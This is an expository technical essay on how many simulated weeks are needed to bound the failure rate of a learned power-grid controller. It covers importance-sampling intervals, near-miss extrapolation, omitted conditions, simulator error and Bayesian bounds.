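Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, show that a bound on the best of several policies needs a correction for the number of candidates. For a fixed list of 14 candidates, dividing the permitted error by 14 raises the number of clean weeks required from 30,000 to about 56,000. That correction isn't enough when developers use each score to design the next version, because they could have produced many more versions than they did. It is safer to freeze the controller and test it once on new scenarios, preferably from weather years not used for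 training or tuning.

### Intervals for weighted samples

Importance sampling gives every failure a weight, so the tester can't simply count failures and use the binomial bound. The usual interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted results, with successes counted as zero. It can be badly wrong when a few weights dominate.

Suppose 10,000 runs produce 400 failures with a weight of 0.00001 each, which together add 0.4 in a million to the estimated failure probability. A second kind of failure has a weight of 0.01 and appears once per campaign on average, adding 1 in a million, so the true probability is 1.4 in a million. About 37% of campaigns will not draw the second kind. Their confidence interval will be 0.36 to 0.44 in a million, which is narrow but excludes the true probability. In a campaign that draws it once, the interval runs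 from below zero to 3.4 in a million.

If the tester can prove that no failure has a weight above 0.01, the empirical Bernstein inequality, a formula for bounded results that Chen and Weng also describe, gives a safer upper limit on the failure probability. For the campaign that missed the second kind of failure, this limit is about 9 in a million. That is much looser than the usual interval but far tighter than the 300 in a million that crude Monte Carlo would give after 10,000 clean runs. If weights can be as large as 8, as in the earlier transformer example, the limit rises to 0.7%, which is too high to be useful.

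Sabot and colleagues use the rule of three to decide when a method like importance sampling is worth trying. For a contingency that occurs f times a year, they bound the error in its annual cost after N simulations by

$$f\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{3\beta^2}{N^2}}$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error, where σ is the standard deviation of the cost. The second accounts for a costly outcome that did not occur in any run, and β is roughly the cost of a complete blackout, €500 million on the 73-bus grid. If 300 simulations of a once-in-100-years contingency cause no damage, the first term is zero. But by the rule of three, the chance of a blackout could still be as high as 1%, which would cost an average of €50,000 a year.

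Importance sampling is designed to reduce the first term, so they recommend it only where that term is larger. The first term became larger after about 8,000 samples for the grid's total risk, but not for most individual contingencies.

### From near misses to failures

A campaign without failures may still contain near misses. Bai, Lam and Engelke (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Variance Reduction*, use them to estimate the failure probability. They run crude Monte Carlo, record a severity for each run, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the severities above a high threshold u. If failure means a severity of at least a, the estimate is

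$$\hat p = \frac{n_u}{n}\left(1+\hat\xi\,\frac{a-u}{\hat\beta}\right)^{-1/\hat\xi}$$

where n_u is the number of runs above the threshold, ξ the shape of the tail and β its scale.

The tests of this method used problems whose failure probabilities were known or well estimated, with a million runs per campaign. In one problem, the true probability was 1.05 in a million, and crude Monte Carlo found no failures in more than 30% of campaigns. Extrapolating from the worst 0.1% of runs gave about the right answer on average and was as precise as crude Monte Carlo with 2.8 million runs. Extrapolating from the worst 1% underestimated the probability by almost half on average. The method also worked on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, where failure meant that random noise changed the classification.

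Extrapolation was unreliable when failure was much further from the threshold. The true probability was 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰, but half the estimates were below 2 × 10⁻¹² and the highest was almost 4 × 10⁻⁸. Carefully designed importance sampling was accurate in both cases, so Bai and colleagues recommend extrapolation only where no such method is available.

For a grid controller, severity could be the highest line loading in each week. Suppose 100 of 10,000 simulated weeks exceed 110% of a line's limit, failure occurs at 150%, and β is 8 percentage points. The estimated probability of failure in a given week is then 0.7 in 10,000 if ξ is zero, 0.1 in 10,000 if ξ is −0.1, and 1.7 in 10,000 if ξ is 0.1. With only 100 near misses, the data can hardly distinguish these values of ξ. The highest estimate is a little over half the upper bound of 3 in 10,000 that the rule of three gives without extrapolation.

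The method also assumes that the tail beyond the threshold follows the fitted family, which Bai and colleagues call "not verifiable in practice". They accept the assumption because most familiar distributions satisfy it. It is more doubtful for a learned controller, which may handle rising loadings smoothly until some unfamiliar input makes it choose a disastrous action. Protection relays also act abruptly. Near misses from overloads contain no information about a voltage collapse, so a tester can't tell from a curve fitted to them that a second kind of failure exists.

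### Conditions the generator cannot produce

Everything so far concerns scenarios that the generator can draw. Call these represented conditions R, and call everything else that could happen on the real grid omitted conditions O. For a failure F,

$$P(F) = P(R)\,P(F\mid R)+P(O)\,P(F\mid O)$$

Neither P(R) nor P(F | O) can exceed 1, so

$$P(F) \le P(F\mid R)+P(O)$$

The probability that the controller fails is at most the probability that it fails under conditions the simulations represent, plus the probability of conditions they omit. Running more simulations can tighten the bound only on the first term.

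Suppose the generator leaves out a kind of storm that occurs once every 20 years. That is one week in 1,040, or a probability of 0.00096 in any given week.

| Simulated weeks without failure | Bound for represented conditions | Omitted storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00096 | 0.00196 |
| 30,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00096 | 0.00106 |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00096 | 0.00097 |

The last 270,000 weeks improve the total by less than a tenth. The true failure rate may be much lower, since the controller might handle the storm, but the campaign provides no evidence that it would.

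Adding the storm to the generator helps far more, but someone has to think of it first. If the controller gets through 300 realistic versions of the storm, the rule of three bounds its failure probability in such storms at 1%. The storms' contribution then falls from 0.00096 to about 0.00001, and the total for 30,000 ordinary weeks falls to 0.00011. Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

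The tester also has to estimate P(O) for conditions that nobody has thought of. One way is to withhold some real years while building the generator, then check whether it could have produced what happened in them. If 40 withheld years contain nothing outside the generator's range, up to 7.2% of years could still contain something outside it, or about 0.0014 a week. Getting this below 0.0001 a week would take about 577 years of records. This is the same 30,000 weeks that the rule of three gives for simulation, but they would have to be real weeks from a grid and climate that hadn't changed, and no grid has such records.

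### Simulator error and wrong probabilities

The simulator can also pass a controller in a week that would have ended in a real blackout. If this happens with probability δ, the bound becomes

$$P(F) \le P_{\text{sim}}(F\mid R)+P(O)+\delta$$

More runs don't reduce δ either. A simulator that correctly reproduces 50 out of 50 recorded disturbances could still get 5.8% of similar disturbances wrong. If such a disturbance occurs once every 100 weeks, δ could be as high as 0.0006 a week, six times the bound from 30,000 clean weeks.

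Robotics researchers have several ways to correct for simulator error, but most need many real trials. Chen and Weng review methods that run the same test in simulation and in reality and estimate the difference, but nobody can run such paired tests with blackouts. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds a model's error for each state and control action with a stated probability. Such a bound could help compare a fast grid model with a detailed one, though a small error may still change whether a relay trips.

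Chen and Weng's own method uses simulators only to choose how to bet, and real results determine the outcomes of the bets. A bad simulator therefore can't invalidate the interval, and in their experiments the intervals were about half as wide as those of other methods. But no simulator can provide a better bet on success than the boldest one described above, so showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 weeks would still take about 30,000 real weeks.

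The generator may also produce every relevant condition but with the wrong probabilities. Suppose the failure probability under the nominal distribution is 0.0001 a week. What it could be in reality depends on how the tester limits the mismatch:

| Assumed limit on the mismatch | Highest real failure probability |
|---|---|
| No scenario is more than three times as likely in reality | 0.0003 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of real from nominal is at most 0.01 | 0.0038 |
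| No event's probability is wrong by more than 0.01 | 0.0101 |

A divergence of 0.01 is small, equivalent to shifting the mean of normally distributed demand by a seventh of a standard deviation. If the controller failed only at very high demand, that shift would raise the probability of failure to about 0.00017. The bound of 0.0038 is much higher because it covers the worst mismatch of that size, in which the extra probability is concentrated on the scenarios where the controller fails.

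The first two limits also rule out conditions the generator omits, because a scenario with zero nominal probability would make both the ratio and the divergence infinite. Vincent and colleagues derive bounds that hold up to a chosen amount of mismatch. The tester still has to justify that amount, and samples from the generator provide no evidence about it.

### Bayesian bounds

A 95% binomial bound comes from a procedure that gives a correct bound in at least 95% of campaigns. A Bayesian bound expresses how strongly someone should believe that the failure rate is low, given the results and their beliefs before the test (the prior distribution).

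If the prior treats every failure rate as equally likely, n clean weeks give a 95% bound of about 3/n, almost the same as before. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1.9/n, so 19,000 clean weeks would be enough instead of 30,000. Now suppose someone gives even odds that the controller never fails, and otherwise treats all failure rates as equally likely. After n clean weeks, their probability that it never fails is

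$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

which reaches 95% after only 18 weeks. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, a 2019 study, warns that conclusions from few or zero failures are seriously sensitive to such assumptions.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a response to this problem. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence supports, and the method then uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable result. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε and wants to claim that it is at most b. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n clean weeks, confidence in the claim is at least

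$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

With ε at one in 100,000 and b at one in 10,000, reaching 95% confidence takes about 8,300 simulated weeks without a failure if θ is 90%, and about 32,700 if θ is 50%. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the simulation needed, but 90% prior confidence in a new learned controller would be hard to justify.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that even cautious use of records that count failures without identifying their type can produce dangerously optimistic claims. An assessor could make the same error with a grid log that doesn't distinguish needless load shedding from a failure to act.

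Bayesian methods don't remove the limit from omitted conditions. An assessor can assign a prior to P(O), but simulated weeks will never update it.

### Worst-case tests for unprecedented conditions

Okullo argues for stress tests that assign no probabilities and check only whether the system survives. This argument is persuasive for omitted conditions, because any figure for their probability, P(O), is largely a guess, and a precise total would hide that.

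An unrestricted worst-case search will always find something that blacks out the grid, so the tester has to decide how severe the conditions may get. A tester who includes a cold spell of −17 °C but excludes −30 °C as absurd is making an unstated judgement about probability. The controller's performance in the tested cases also doesn't show how it would perform in untested cases.

A threshold can replace an exact probability, as it can when planners rank events by risk. If an operator will accept one failure in 10,000 weeks, any condition that makes the controller fail has to be rarer than once in 192 years. Engineers may be able to judge whether a given storm or pipeline failure is that rare. If they can't conclude that it is, the operator needs either a controller that can handle the event or a way to take back control in time to prevent harm.
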